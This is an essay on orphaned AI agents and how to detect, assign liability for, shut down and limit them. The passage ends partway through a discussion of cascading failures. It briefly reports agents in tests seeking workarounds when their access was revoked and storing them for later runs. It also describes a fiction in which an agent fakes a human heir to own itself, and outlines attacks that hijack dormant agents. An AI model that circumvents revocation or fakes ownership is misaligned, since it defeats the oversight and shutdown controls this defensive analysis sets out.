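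A registry covers only the agents that somebody entered in it. Kang and Wang assume a single registry for the whole organisation and leave open how several teams would combine separate ones. The registry therefore still has to be compared with credentials and network traffic. It also depends on someone answering its reminders. If nobody answers, the registry doesn't show whether the owner is on holiday, has left the company or has died, so a colleague has to find out.

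## How could anyone else tell, and who answers for an agent whose owner is gone?

If an owner never looks for an agent, outsiders such as the companies that host its parts or the people it writes to will probably notice it first. Each can see some of what the agent does but can't easily tell whether anyone still wants it done.

### What outsiders can see

The company that provides the model usually has the most information about what an agent is doing. It receives every request from the runtime, including the instruction, the new listings and any notes from memory, and it knows which account pays. It could work out that the flat-hunter's software has been writing to landlords every morning since January. But it couldn't tell from the requests that the flat-hunter has signed a lease, because the agent doesn't read the lease. Plenty of people look for a flat for months, and a customer who was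 still looking would send the same requests.

The provider could learn more from its record of when somebody last signed in to the account. It could write to every customer whose key sends requests on a fixed timer although nobody has signed in for three months. It could do this without reading anyone's prompts. The provider would lose some income whenever a customer realised that an agent was no longer needed. If the agent also answers its owner's routine email, the reply might come from the agent.

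The provider sees nothing if the model runs on the owner's machine. If the runtime switches between several providers, each sees only part of the work.

A cloud host sees a customer, a bill and a running machine. It can usually tell that the machine connects to a model provider every half hour, but encryption hides what the two exchange. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have proposed "know-your-customer" checks for companies that rent out computing power. These checks would help a host find the right person to contact, but the host still wouldn't know what the machine was for.

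A landlord sees one polite email from a real person's address. When nobody comes to the viewing, the landlord will probably blame bad manners. Emailing to ask whether the person is still looking doesn't help much, because the agent answers and has no reason to say no, but the landlord could find out by phoning the person.

Online services are better placed because they can require an account. Desai and Riedl give the example of an agent that makes phone calls, which would need a service such as Twilio that requires an authenticated account. A paid service also has a means of payment on file. Desai and Riedl expect companies to keep these links to customers in order to trace crime and defamation. The same records could lead to the owner of a forgotten agent if the owner's details are current. However, some agents control the mouse and keyboard and use websites as a person would, so a site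 may mistake the agent for its owner.

Some companies have gone to court to find out which of their visitors are agents. In March 2026, a US court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, an AI company whose browser could shop on Amazon's site for its users. Desai and Riedl report that the order covered both the shopping and Perplexity's concealment of it. The order is preliminary and doesn't decide the case.

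A regulator normally learns of a problem only when somebody complains. It may then have the power to demand records from the provider, the host and the email company, and compare them. OpenAI and Hugging Face worked out who was behind the July 2026 attack only after combining the evidence each of them held. But few regulators would investigate unwanted letters to landlords that thoroughly.

### Labels that lead back to an owner

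Zittrain and colleagues discuss giving agents a sort of licence plate. Data sent by an agent would have a label saying it came from an agent and how to reach the person or program behind it. The label needn't reveal a name, just as someone can report a car's number plate without learning who was driving, because the law restricts who can link the number to a person. Zittrain suggests capping people's liability for harm caused by labelled agents, to encourage labelling. He also expects businesses to become suspicious of unlabelled agents. For example, a pizzeria would have good reason to check who was behind an unlabelled agent's order for a thousand pizzas.

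Alan Chan and colleagues developed similar ideas in two 2024 papers. *Visibility into AI Agents* considers identifiers, real-time monitoring and logs of what agents do. *IDs for AI Systems* proposes an identifier for each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, so that an investigator knows where to start after an incident. Identifying only the model would help far less here, because many other agents use the same model as the flat-hunter's.

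South and colleagues go further with what they call authenticated delegation. It lets a website or another agent check that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has allowed the action. The person signs in and issues a digital credential containing an identifier for the agent, its permissions and their limits, and some information about the person. A cryptographic signature protects the credential, and the website verifies this signature before it does what the agent asks.

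The design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols people already use to let an app read their calendar or to sign in to one site with an account from another. South and colleagues use the example of booking a flight. A user could paste a card number into the prompt and ask the agent to keep to a budget, but then the spending limit depends entirely on the model's behaviour. With authenticated delegation, the booking site would store the card and enforce the limit itself. Because the site does the checking, the method also works for an agent whose model runs at home, where no provider can see it.

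But such a credential, like the login Marla gave her book-buying agent, doesn't show that the owner still wants the work done. In April a letting website could correctly confirm that the flat-hunter had allowed her agent to arrange viewings, but not that she still wanted them. To help show that, the credential would need a date by which she had to renew it, or at least a record of its purpose that somebody could check.

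Most of the methods websites use today are older and cruder. A site can use a file called robots.txt to ask bots to stay away, typically by listing the names they use, such as OpenAI's GPTBot. A bot can ignore the file or use another name. Many services require a key for automated access, but the key identifies an account and doesn't show whether a person or an agent is using it. ERC-8004, a scheme for agents on the Ethereum blockchain, gives them an identity and a reputation that they can take from one service to another.

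Standards bodies are also working on the problem. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has been working on cryptographic signatures for automated visitors to websites. Such standards are normally voluntary, so their effect depends on how many websites and agent developers use them.

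Privacy is a serious objection to all of these schemes. If every agent has a permanent number, a company that sees the number on several websites can link the visits and learn about the owner's life without ever learning the owner's name. The agent might, for example, be looking up an illness or a divorce lawyer. Zittrain's protected layer hides the name but doesn't prevent this linking. South and colleagues describe separate credentials for work and private life, which would make it harder. They also want credentials that tie an agent to a verified person, partly to protect online spaces meant for humans. If websites everywhere demanded these, people would find it much harder to use an agent anonymously.

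Labels also don't help with agents that don't carry one. This is a serious problem for fraud, since a criminal can leave the label off or steal someone else's, but it matters less for forgotten agents, because most people who forget an agent never meant to hide it. If the products they use attach a label by default, it will still be there after they lose interest. Such a default would be fairly easy to introduce if most agents came from a few large platforms, a possibility that Zittrain raises. But it would come too late for agents that have already been forgotten, unless the platform or a software update adds a label to them.

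Even a perfect label only leads to whoever registered the agent, and that person may be gone.

### When a human agent's authority ends

The missing owner may be an employee who has left, a firm that has closed or a person who has died. The law has rules for these situations because human agents can also outlast the people they work for. In law, an agent is someone who agrees to act for another person, the principal, and under the principal's control.

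The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out when an agent's authority ends. It is a private body's summary of American judge-made law, not a statute, though courts often follow it. The right-hand column below adds what an AI agent would need to apply the same rules.

| What happens to the principal | When a human agent's authority ends | What an AI agent would need |
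|---|---|---|
| A person dies (section 3.07) | When the agent has notice of the death | News of the death in something the agent reads |
| A person loses mental capacity (3.08) | When the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has recognised it, unless a written document keeps the authority alive | A message from a relative or a court |
| A firm ceases to exist or begins to close down (3.07) | At that point, unless the law provides otherwise | A check of the company register |
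| Circumstances change (3.09) | When the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree | Evidence such as the signed lease, and a reason to look for it |
| The principal withdraws permission (3.10) | When the agent has notice of this | An instruction that reaches the agent's settings |

The rule on changed circumstances fits the flat-hunter's case almost exactly. A human assistant who saw her signed lease would immediately lose the authority to arrange viewings, even without being told to stop, because anyone would realise she no longer wanted them. Her AI agent, however, keeps its access to her mailbox until somebody cancels it.

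A human agent's authority doesn't expire just because time passes. Under Utah law, for example, an agent can keep using a power of attorney no matter how long ago the principal signed it, unless the document sets a limit. This authority is also Newtonian in Zittrain's sense, in that it continues until something stops it. The law relies on the agent to notice when the principal has died or changed plans, which works fairly well with people.

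An agent's authority may end without outsiders knowing. Suppose a firm's purchasing clerk resigns and places one more order with a regular supplier the next day. The clerk no longer has actual authority, meaning permission from the firm. But under section 3.11 the clerk may still have apparent authority, which lasts as long as the supplier can reasonably believe the clerk acts for the firm. If nobody has told the supplier about the resignation, the firm will probably have to pay.

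*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that the principal bears the risk of a false appearance of authority because the principal is responsible for managing that appearance. If outsiders had to bear the risk, they would soon refuse to deal with agents. The Restatement also covers someone who never gave an agent authority but carelessly let others believe they had. Under section 2.05, that person may be liable to anyone who justifiably relied on that belief and suffered a loss as a result.

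A court could easily extend this reasoning to software. If a purchasing agent keeps ordering after the employee who built it has left, the supplier sees orders from the usual account in the usual form. The firm could have closed the account, and the supplier had no way of knowing it should be closed, so it seems fair for the firm to pay. But this reasoning protects only outsiders who reasonably believed the orders were authorized. A supplier who had read in the newspaper that the firm was closing would have a much weaker claim.

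### Is software an agent in law?

Under ordinary agency law, a machine or computer program can't be an agent, even if it acts as an intermediary (Kleinberger, 2011). Zittrain, by contrast, wants people to treat AI agents as agents in the legal sense, so that they have to put their users' interests before those of the companies that make them.

Desai and Riedl share his concern about loyalty and propose training models to be loyal to their users, but they object to treating software as a legal agent. One reason is that agency begins when two parties agree to it, and software can't agree to anything. Another is that agency law controls agents partly through fear of consequences. A human agent who exceeds the principal's permission may lose pay, owe damages or have to honour the contract personally, and none of this deters a program.

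Desai and Riedl worry mainly that if the law treats an agent as somebody who acts independently, the company behind it can escape responsibility by blaming the agent. Air Canada tried this after its chatbot wrongly told a customer in 2022 that he could have a discount. The airline suggested to a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected the argument in 2024. Desai and Riedl fear that companies will keep trying, and that granting software legal personality, as some scholars favour, would protect them in the way that limited liability protects a corporation's owners.

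Forgotten agents are another reason to agree with them. Under the Restatement, a dead person's agent keeps its authority until it has notice of the death. If that rule applied directly to software, an agent that never reads the news or its owner's personal mail could keep its authority forever, and its authority would last longer the less its owner had allowed it to read. The rule makes sense only for agents who can be expected to hear about a death and understand what it means for them.

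*AI Agents and the Law* notes that outsiders can normally assume that an agent guarantees its own authority. They can therefore claim against a human agent who turns out to have had none, but a forgotten program usually has no money to pay such a claim.

### Who would be liable instead?

Under Desai and Riedl's principle, the companies behind AI agents should answer for their products. This works best when one company supplies the whole agent and runs it for its customers, because that company knows who they are and when they last signed in, and it can stop the agent. It is less clear whom the principle would cover when somebody has installed free software such as OpenClaw, connected it to a commercial model and rented a server from another company. Terms of service also make the principle harder to apply, since software companies commonly use them to disclaim responsibility for imperfect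 operation.

An employee's departure is the easiest of the three cases because the firm still exists. The agent used the firm's accounts for the firm's business, and the firm could have asked about it before the employee left. If the agent causes an outsider a loss, the firm is the obvious party to claim against. The departed employee can do less about the agent, since the firm should have cancelled their access on their last day.

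When a firm closes, somebody has to wind up its affairs. If that person finds the agent, they can close the accounts, and an outsider may be able to claim a share of what is left. If nobody finds the agent until years later, the firm will no longer exist, its money will have gone to its creditors, and its former owners will usually have limited liability. Anyone with a complaint would then have to turn to the host or the model provider, which can shut the agent down but will deny that it owes anything.

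Anyone with a claim over a dead owner's agent would normally bring it against the estate, at least until the executor has distributed the property. They might also have to show that the owner had been careless while alive, for example by giving the agent a saved card and no spending limit. Executors are used to dealing with bank accounts and unpaid bills, but few would think to look for a program on a rented server. A yearly receipt from a hosting company may be their best clue.

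The law on this is unsettled, because courts have heard few cases about AI agents and apparently none about one that kept running after its owner was gone. Most victims would also find it more useful to know who can stop the agent now than who might have to pay damages years later. The email company can suspend the agent's mailbox and the host can switch off its server without first deciding who was at fault.

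### Duties to watch over a system

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them while they are in use and interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor how the system operates, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if the logs are under their control.

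These rules would be good for preventing forgotten agents, but they cover few such agents. The high-risk category includes systems used for recruitment, exams, credit decisions and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain products. An agent that still rejects job applications after the personnel manager has left would probably qualify. The flat-hunter's agent would fall outside the category, and the duties for users also exclude purely personal use.

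The duties haven't started yet, either. A law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The Act also largely exempts high-risk systems in use before its duties begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. This could exempt the old, unaltered agents that people are most likely to have forgotten.

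Even where Article 26 requires a firm to monitor its agents, nobody is left to do so once the firm closes.

### An invented law of inheritance

*Agent Inheritance Protocol*, the design fiction from August 2026, describes an invented standard that requires every agent to have a human owner. The standard applies to agents on a blockchain, where no host can switch them off. Owners can name an heir, and a registry records deaths. After an owner dies, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If nobody claims it, verified humans vote on a new owner, and if too few vote, the agent passes to a jointly governed commons.

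*Agent Inheritance Protocol* then tests its own proposal in a game of attack and defense played with the help of language models. In one scenario, a thief bribes the people who certify deaths to declare a living woman dead, then takes over her agents. In another, someone hides a man's death so that his agents keep earning for whoever holds his keys. The most serious problem is that an heir who will inherit an agent automatically has a reason to kill its owner. The designers respond by requiring several independent witnesses, delaying the transfer and letting the supposedly dead person object, but each fix adds another official to a system they had designed to work without any.

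In the last move, an agent follows all the rules. It pays people to pass identity checks on its behalf, invents a human heir and inherits itself through that heir. The records then show a verified human owner who doesn't exist. According to the paper, compliance would also be voluntary, since an agent built without the standard could ignore it.

This is fiction, so it isn't evidence that any agent has done such a thing or is likely to. The paper's more useful idea comes from animal law. The owner of a domestic animal is responsible for the harm it does, but nobody is responsible for a truly wild one, so many places make it an offence to abandon a pet. A similar rule for agents would make owners responsible for shutting an agent down or handing it over, without waiting to see whether it does harm. For agents that nobody can stop, the paper suggests controlling access to the services they try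 to use. Exchanges and other services would refuse to deal with a blockchain agent, for example.

For an agent on ordinary servers, a will could do much of what the imaginary standard does. A person could leave the executor a list of agents and accounts, with instructions to pass each one to a named person or shut it down. The paper leaves open what should happen to an agent that no heir will accept. If it is on a rented server, the executor can close the account. An agent on a blockchain keeps running until its money is gone, and anyone can restart it by sending more.

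## How is an agent ended so that it stays ended?

An owner or executor who finds a forgotten agent often can't end it just by quitting the program. A background service may restart it, other systems may keep sending it requests, and work it has scheduled or handed to another agent can go ahead without it. Its credentials keep working until somebody cancels them.

### A careless shutdown

Suppose a garden centre has an agent that reorders stock. The agent checks the stock records every morning, and the tills send it a request whenever something runs low. It orders by email and through a supplier's website, which it accesses with a token. A helper agent on a rented server chases late deliveries, and takes over the ordering if it gets no signal from the main agent for 24 hours. The firm has bought a new stock system, so the manager switches the main agent off.

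| Time | What the manager does | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 17:00 | She quits the agent's program. | A background service restarts it a minute later. |
| Friday 17:20 | She turns off its morning schedule and goes home. | At 19:45 a till reports that compost is low, and the agent orders 40 bags. |
| Saturday 09:10 | She sees the order and uninstalls the program. | At 09:10 on Sunday the helper has had no signal for 24 hours and starts ordering. |
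| Monday 08:30 | She finds the helper's orders and cancels the rented server. | At 09:00 the email company sends an order that the agent wrote on Thursday and scheduled for Monday. |
| Monday 09:30 | She phones the supplier to cancel that order. | Three weeks later, a contractor's old test script places an order with its copy of the agent's token. |

In each case, the manager stops one part but another part, stored elsewhere, carries on, even though nothing has malfunctioned. Uninstalling the main agent even triggers the helper.

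### The same agent, shut down in order

With a week's notice, she could have ended the agent in eight steps.

1. From Monday to Thursday, she finds out what depends on the agent. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Guy Bourgault of Concentrix, a technology-services company, recommends auditing its last 60 days of activity. She also reads its full list of jobs, and finds a quarterly stock count that the audit would have missed. A script for sending invoices turns out to share the agent's email token, so she gives the script its own. Otherwise she would have learned about the script when the invoices stopped.
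2. At 16:00 on Friday, she disables everything that can start a run. She begins with the helper's instruction to take over, then removes the tills' link to the agent, its schedules and the background service. While any of these is live, a new run could create more work as she clears up the old.
3. At 16:15, she cancels queued work, including Monday's email, which the email company would send whether or not the agent still existed. Help Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?* advises sorting such work by whether someone can still undo it. That is quick for a draft and slow for a payment already on its way.
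4. At 16:30, she stops the helper and then the main agent. She first takes away the main agent's permission to start helpers, so that it can't replace the one it has lost.
5. At 16:40, she revokes the tokens for the supplier's site and the mailbox, and the key for the model. The contractor's copy stops working too. She leaves this until the agents have stopped because a running agent that loses access may look for a way round, as many did in the tests by Jha and colleagues.
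6. At 16:50, she disables the agent's accounts with the supplier and in the firm's login system, and sets a date four weeks away for deleting them. Bourgault advises deactivating an agent before removing it, in case the firm needs it back. Without a date, the disabled agent could become one more thing that everybody forgets.
7. Before that date, she archives its logs, its instructions and a list of its orders, since deleting an account may delete its logs. If the supplier disputes an order next year, the firm will have to show what the agent did.
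8. At 17:00, she tests the shutdown by sending a low-stock request to the agent's old address and trying the old tokens. All of these should fail. She checks for new orders on Monday morning, and again after the date of the next quarterly count.

Help Net Security suggests checking the last step by recording when the firm disabled the agent's identity and when anything last acted under it. If the last action came after the identity was disabled, something is still working. This check requires the agent to have had its own credentials. Shanti Greene of AnswerRocket, an AI company, told IT Brew that each agent should have a unique key.

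In an emergency, such as an agent emptying a bank account, revoking the agent's credentials comes first, and checking what else depended on it can wait. AWS's *Define an agent lifecycle with clear SME ownership, testing, and governance* recommends an automatic switch that revokes an agent's permissions and halts it at once. For planned retirements, it recommends a slower scripted procedure that starts by checking what depends on the agent.

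Practitioners disagree about how much to keep. Will Pocknell of Insight, a technology company, described the clean-up to IT Brew as removing almost every sign that the agent had existed. The Help Net Security article gives a good reason to be careful about deletion. In its example, an agent helps decide loan applications for 18 months, and two years after it is replaced, a rejected applicant's lawyer asks for the reasons. A copy of the agent's final settings isn't enough, because the lender needs the model, instructions, data and policy from the day of the refusal. I would delete anything that could run again and any customer data that nobody needs, but keep the records that explain past decisions.

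All of this advice comes from practitioners. The Help Net Security author works for Sprinto, which sells software for retiring AI systems in this way, and AWS sells a platform for agents. None of these sources reports how often shutting an agent down in this order still leaves something running.

### Revocation and de-provisioning

The manager revoked the agent's tokens and later deleted its accounts. A firm that only revokes the tokens leaves the agent's identity in place. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, distinguishes revocation, which ends an agent's current access, from de-provisioning, which permanently removes its identity and all its permissions. After revocation alone, the agent may still be registered with systems that trust it, and could get new tokens if someone reactivates it.

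When an employee leaves, a company can already use a standard called SCIM to remove that person's accounts from every connected application. A draft extension gives agents a record like the ones SCIM keeps for employees. When an administrator deletes an agent's record, the login system cancels the agent's credentials and notifies the connected systems, which take the agent off their access lists. Somebody also transfers or shuts down whatever the agent owned. The extension was still experimental in October 2025. It also can't remove an agent from a system that isn't connected, so the garden centre's manager would have to close the account with the supplier herself.

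Revoking an agent's permissions may not stop a long task already under way, because some systems check permissions only when a task begins. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that a change in permissions interrupt work in progress.

Delegated tokens are harder to cancel. In some designs, an agent can make a more limited copy of its token for a helper without contacting the original issuer. This is fast, but if the user then cancels the first agent's access, there is no clear way to cancel the copies at once, a problem South calls "largely unsolved". The agent could instead request each helper's token from a central server, which is slower but makes the tokens simpler to cancel.

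Help Net Security recommends short-lived credentials that cover a single action, so that nobody has to revoke them afterwards. This works if the credentials really expire, but many short-lived credentials renew automatically. A stolen copy soon expires, but a forgotten agent can keep renewing its own, so renewal has to depend on a person at some point. *Risks and Controls* notes that current systems rely on fast-expiring credentials where no central issuer can announce a cancellation, and that these are poorly suited to long-running agents.

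South also suggests limiting the number of times an agent can use a credential. An agent that makes one request a second could make 3,600 requests with a credential that lasts an hour, but only ten with a credential limited to ten uses. A forgotten agent that sends one email a week would take ten weeks to send the ten emails that the second credential allows.

### Coordinated and recursive shutdown

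Someone has to know everything an agent has started before they can stop it all. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) describes a "coordinated shutdown" for laboratories that test AI agents. The laboratory records all the work each agent starts or delegates, and keeps the records where the agents can't alter them. When a test has to end, a controller uses these records to cancel running and waiting tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. It also disables saved instructions that could restart the work, such as the workaround that one agent in Jha and colleagues' pilot study stored for later runs.

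Lu covers the problem the garden centre had, a task that starts when an agent's regular signal stops. The controller has to disable that task before it stops the agent. If the agent provides a service that must continue, a trusted replacement takes over first. A separate verifier then checks for running programs, waiting tasks and access that still works. This is often much easier than controlling the agent, because the verifier can detect a running program without having to interpret its plan. When the danger is urgent, the verifier runs after the shutdown so that checking doesn't delay it.

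If the records are incomplete, the controller can't easily separate the agent's work from everyone else's and may interrupt unrelated tasks. An agent set up three years ago by someone who has since left probably has no such records, so whoever finds it would have to reconstruct them from logins and bills.

Shutting down an agent also doesn't undo what it has already done. If it has ordered 40 bags of compost, only the supplier can cancel the order. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes "rollbacks", tools that would help void or undo an agent's actions. A bank or a shop could offer these for payments and orders, at least for a few days. But a rollback can't make a stranger forget members' phone numbers that a club's agent has emailed him.

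*Risks and Controls* is especially concerned with sub-agents because they can keep running unseen after an organisation has ended the agent that supervised them. It recommends recursive shutdown, in which the supervisor tells its sub-agents to stop as it shuts down. A supervisor that has crashed can't do that, so two of the paper's other recommended controls are also worth having. A limited lifespan makes an orphaned sub-agent stop by itself. The platform can also cap how many sub-agents run at once, how often they call other services and how much computing they use, which doesn't end the orphans but limits what they can do in the meantime.

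Neither Lu nor *Risks and Controls* reports an experiment with these controls. *L3M* describes a runtime with recursive shutdown that its developers at Amazon have built. The runtime records which agent started which. Retiring an agent deletes the record of its permissions and budget, along with the records of all its descendants, starting with the most distant.

### Time to live

All these procedures start when somebody decides to end the agent. Nobody makes that decision about a forgotten agent, so Zittrain and colleagues discuss making agents stop by default, an idea Zittrain borrows from the internet's infrastructure.

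Data crosses the internet in small packets, which routers pass from one to the next. Each packet carries a number called its time to live. The standard *Internet Protocol* (RFC Editor, 1981), or RFC 791, requires the sender to set this number and each point on the route to reduce it. If it reaches zero before the packet arrives, the network destroys the packet. The standard compares the number to a "self destruct time limit".

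A packet's time-to-live number officially counts seconds. *Time to Live (TTL)*, from Connected: An Internet Encyclopedia, explains that in practice it counts hops, because every router must subtract at least one, even if it handles the packet in much less than a second. The field has eight bits, so its highest possible value is 255. According to Hall (2000), in *Internet Core Protocols*, the field exists to stop packets caught in a loop from tying up the network. If two routers have faulty directions, each may keep sending a packet back to the other. A packet that starts with 64 will make about 64 hops between them before a router discards it.

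Zittrain would give agents a similar limit. After a certain number of steps, an agent would pause until a person restarted it. Some kinds of agent might get more steps than others. Outsiders could see the limit, so an agent with a million steps would attract suspicion.

The rule has worked for packets for decades, but nobody seems to have tried Zittrain's version on agents, which differ from packets in important ways. Routers do the counting for packets, and a sender doesn't control the routers along the way, whereas an agent takes its steps inside a runtime that its owner controls. Losing a packet also does little harm, because *Internet Protocol* doesn't guarantee reliable delivery and other software can send the packet again, but an agent that stops halfway through a job may leave a customer waiting. Finally, Zittrain's resting agent is dormant rather than gone like an expired packet,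 so somebody still has to de-provision it unless the limit also cancels its credentials.

### Steps, dates and money

A limit on an agent can be in steps, days or money. The table shows how long each limit would let three agents run, if ten steps cost 2 cents. The first agent is stuck in a loop and takes a step every second. The other two take ten steps per run.

| Limit | Stuck in a loop | Runs every half hour | Runs once a month |
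|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 steps | 2.8 hours | 21 days | 83 years |
| 90 days | 90 days | 90 days | 90 days |
| $50 | 6.9 hours | 52 days | 208 years |

The step limit works well for the loop but doesn't help with the monthly agent. The end date stops all three agents, but the loop would take nearly 7.8 million steps before then. It therefore makes sense to set an end date and at least one of the other limits, and to stop the agent at whichever comes first.

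A spending limit can cover purchases as well as computing. But a limit on the model's bill has no effect on an agent whose model runs free of charge on the owner's machine, and it allows more steps whenever prices fall. The limit also has to apply to total spending, because a monthly allowance may only make the agent pause until the next month. *Risks and Controls* recommends a limit on total spending for containing agents that copy themselves.

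### What copying does to a limit

If an agent with a limit of B steps can start other agents (its children), the total number of steps depends on what limit the children get.

If every child agent gets a fresh limit of B, the total has no bound, because an agent can use its last step to start a child that does the same, and the chain can continue forever.

The children might instead inherit whatever their parent has left. Say an agent with n steps left takes one step and then hands over to two children, each with n − 1. If T(n) is the largest total the family can reach, then

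T(n) = 1 + 2T(n − 1), with T(0) = 0.

The totals for limits of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 1, 3, 7 and 15, and the total for a limit of B is T(B) = 2^B − 1. The family dies out because no line of descent can be longer than B steps, but it may be very large by then.

Under a third rule, the children divide the n − 1 steps that remain after the parent's step. If each child and its descendants together stay within that child's share, the whole family takes at most 1 + (n − 1) = n steps. The same reasoning holds for every generation, so the total can never exceed B, however many agents there are.

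| Limit B | Fresh limit for each child | Two children inherit the remainder | Children divide the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No bound | 7 | 3 |
| 10 | No bound | 1,023 | 10 |
| 30 | No bound | 1,073,741,823 | 30 |

The inheritance rule is safe for packets because a router normally sends on one packet for each one it receives, so the total is just B. If agents that each start two more used the same rule, a limit of 30 would allow more than a billion steps.

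*L3M* applies the third rule to budgets, which it describes as "lent, not minted". An agent takes its child's budget out of its own, so the first agent and all its descendants can together spend no more than the first was given. A computer-checked proof confirms this limit for one batch of loans, but later loans and repayments need a further argument. This is stronger evidence than the other proposals offer. However, the trials measured how much work the agents did and what it cost to review, and did not test whether forgotten agents stopped.

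Dates are easier to pass on, because children who inherit their parent's end date all stop on the same day. With a cap of 50 agents at a time, each taking 480 steps a day, a family with 90 days left can take at most 2.16 million steps. If each child gets a fresh 90 days, the family can run forever without exceeding the cap. The lifespans and population caps in *Risks and Controls* therefore work much better together if children can't outlive the original date.

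### The costs of expiry

When an agent expires, something people rely on may break. In an example from Help Net Security, an agent keeps a customer's record up to date, and another system reads that record every Monday. Someone deletes the agent, and weeks later the company sends the customer a renewal quote based on old information. The same could happen if the agent expired.

Warnings and a pause before deletion help. A company will also usually find out about a wrong expiry sooner than about a forgotten agent, because people tend to complain soon after something they need stops, but nobody complains about an agent that runs for no reason. The exception is an agent that waits for emergencies. If it watches a freezer full of vaccines, for example, its expiry should set off an alarm, and it should keep watching until a person or a replacement takes over.

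People can also start renewing agents out of habit. A company with 1,000 agents and a 90-day limit has to make about 4,000 renewal decisions a year, or 16 every working day, and people who approve that many requests soon stop reading them. For human review in general, *Risks and Controls* sensibly suggests limiting each reviewer's load and planting known mistakes to see whether reviewers catch them. A company could add an obviously obsolete agent to the renewal list and see who renews it. It could also give longer limits to agents that can do little damage.

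Expiry stops an agent unless someone renews it, whereas the quarterly review of all agents that AWS recommends leaves them running if nobody does it. Expiry should work best on orphaned agents, because an owner who has left the company or died can't renew them. It is weaker for someone like the flat-hunter, who might click "renew" without thinking, although the renewal message might also remind her that the agent exists.

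Renewal should require a login that the agent doesn't have, so that it can't approve the renewal in its owner's place. The limit should also be stored where the agent can't edit it. In *L3M*, an agent can't write to the record that holds its own permissions and budget. An agent can safely be allowed to move its end date earlier, but not later.

This is still difficult to put into practice. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and names enforcing permissions while an agent is running as one of the two main unresolved gaps. A model provider, a host or a login system could keep the count for agents that depend on it. Owners can always remove the limit on a computer they fully control, but someone who merely forgets an agent has no more reason to remove the limit than to remove a label.

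## Could forgotten agents add up to a catastrophe?

Most forgotten agents do little or nothing, so a catastrophe would take either a great many of them acting at once or a few that nobody can stop. The damage would also have to spread across many organisations faster than people could halt or repair it. This could happen in four ways: one event might trigger many agents at once, an attacker might take over dormant ones, automated systems might trigger each other, or agents might earn enough to cover their own running costs. Each depends on at least one step with little evidence behind it.

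### One event wakes many agents

Suppose a payroll company emails its 100,000 business customers to say that its bank details are changing. If one customer in 50 has a forgotten agent that reads incoming mail, 2,000 agents start running within a few minutes. A cloud service that recovers from an outage could have a similar effect, as thousands of runtimes run the jobs they missed. So could a provider that points a retired model's name to a successor.

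This does no harm if the agents file the email and become idle again. Even if each agent independently has a one in a hundred chance of making a costly mistake, there would be only about 20 mistakes, each at a different firm. It would be much worse if all the agents made the same mistake. Many of them use the same few models, and an email that misleads one copy of a model may well mislead the others. If the email led every agent to pay an invoice twice, there could be 2,000 double payments before anyone had read it.

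The idea that many agents would make the same mistake is the least supported step. In the tests by Jha and colleagues, agents that ran into errors went wrong in various ways. Nobody seems to have tested whether thousands of neglected agents, woken at once, would make the same mistake. If they did so because of a common cause, it might also be possible to correct them together. The provider can point the model's name somewhere else, and the payroll company can send a correction, which the same agents will read.

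It is also unclear how many agents there will be to reactivate. TechRadar's *Forget the AI apocalypse, businesses face a real risk in agent sprawl* cites a Gartner estimate that the average Fortune 500 company could have more than 150,000 agents by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. The executives in IBM's survey expected an average of 1,661 by 2027. Gartner's figure is about 90 times as large, though the two cover different companies and years and may count different things.

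### An attacker takes over dormant agents

By Arrakis's count, a stranger could start about a quarter of dormant agents. But to carry out a large attack, someone would also have to find the addresses of thousands of agents at different companies, get them to follow new instructions, and use their access before the companies noticed.

Attacks on ordinary computers have spread that fast. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) describes the Morris worm, which Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released on 2 November 1988. He wanted his self-copying program to measure the size of the network, but within hours it had overwhelmed some 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet. Morris briefly considered releasing a second worm to stop the first, then realised that he had lost control. Administrators who mostly didn't know each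 other analysed the program overnight and worked out a defence.

The worm could spread because many machines had the same weaknesses. Dormant agents might also share a weakness if thousands of them ran on one platform with the same unsafe default setting. But an attacker would have to discover each agent's own webhook address, and some webhooks can only make an agent repeat its usual job. Starting an agent is therefore much easier than controlling what it does, and there is hardly any evidence that someone could control thousands.

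A capable attacker might not bother with other people's agents. The same essay quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's vice-president of strategic futures, who expects malicious people to deploy swarms of agents built for the purpose. Dormant agents would give such an attacker working logins, and somebody else would pay the bill. That makes them useful for stealing from many firms, but the thefts would look much like those criminals already commit with stolen passwords.

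### Automated systems set each other off

The two pricing rules on Amazon drove up the price of one book. Similar feedback contributed to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones index of US shares fell by nearly 1,000 points, about 9 per cent, mostly within minutes, and then recovered most of the loss.

The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators for futures and shares. At 2:32 p.m. on May 6, when traders were already nervous, a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

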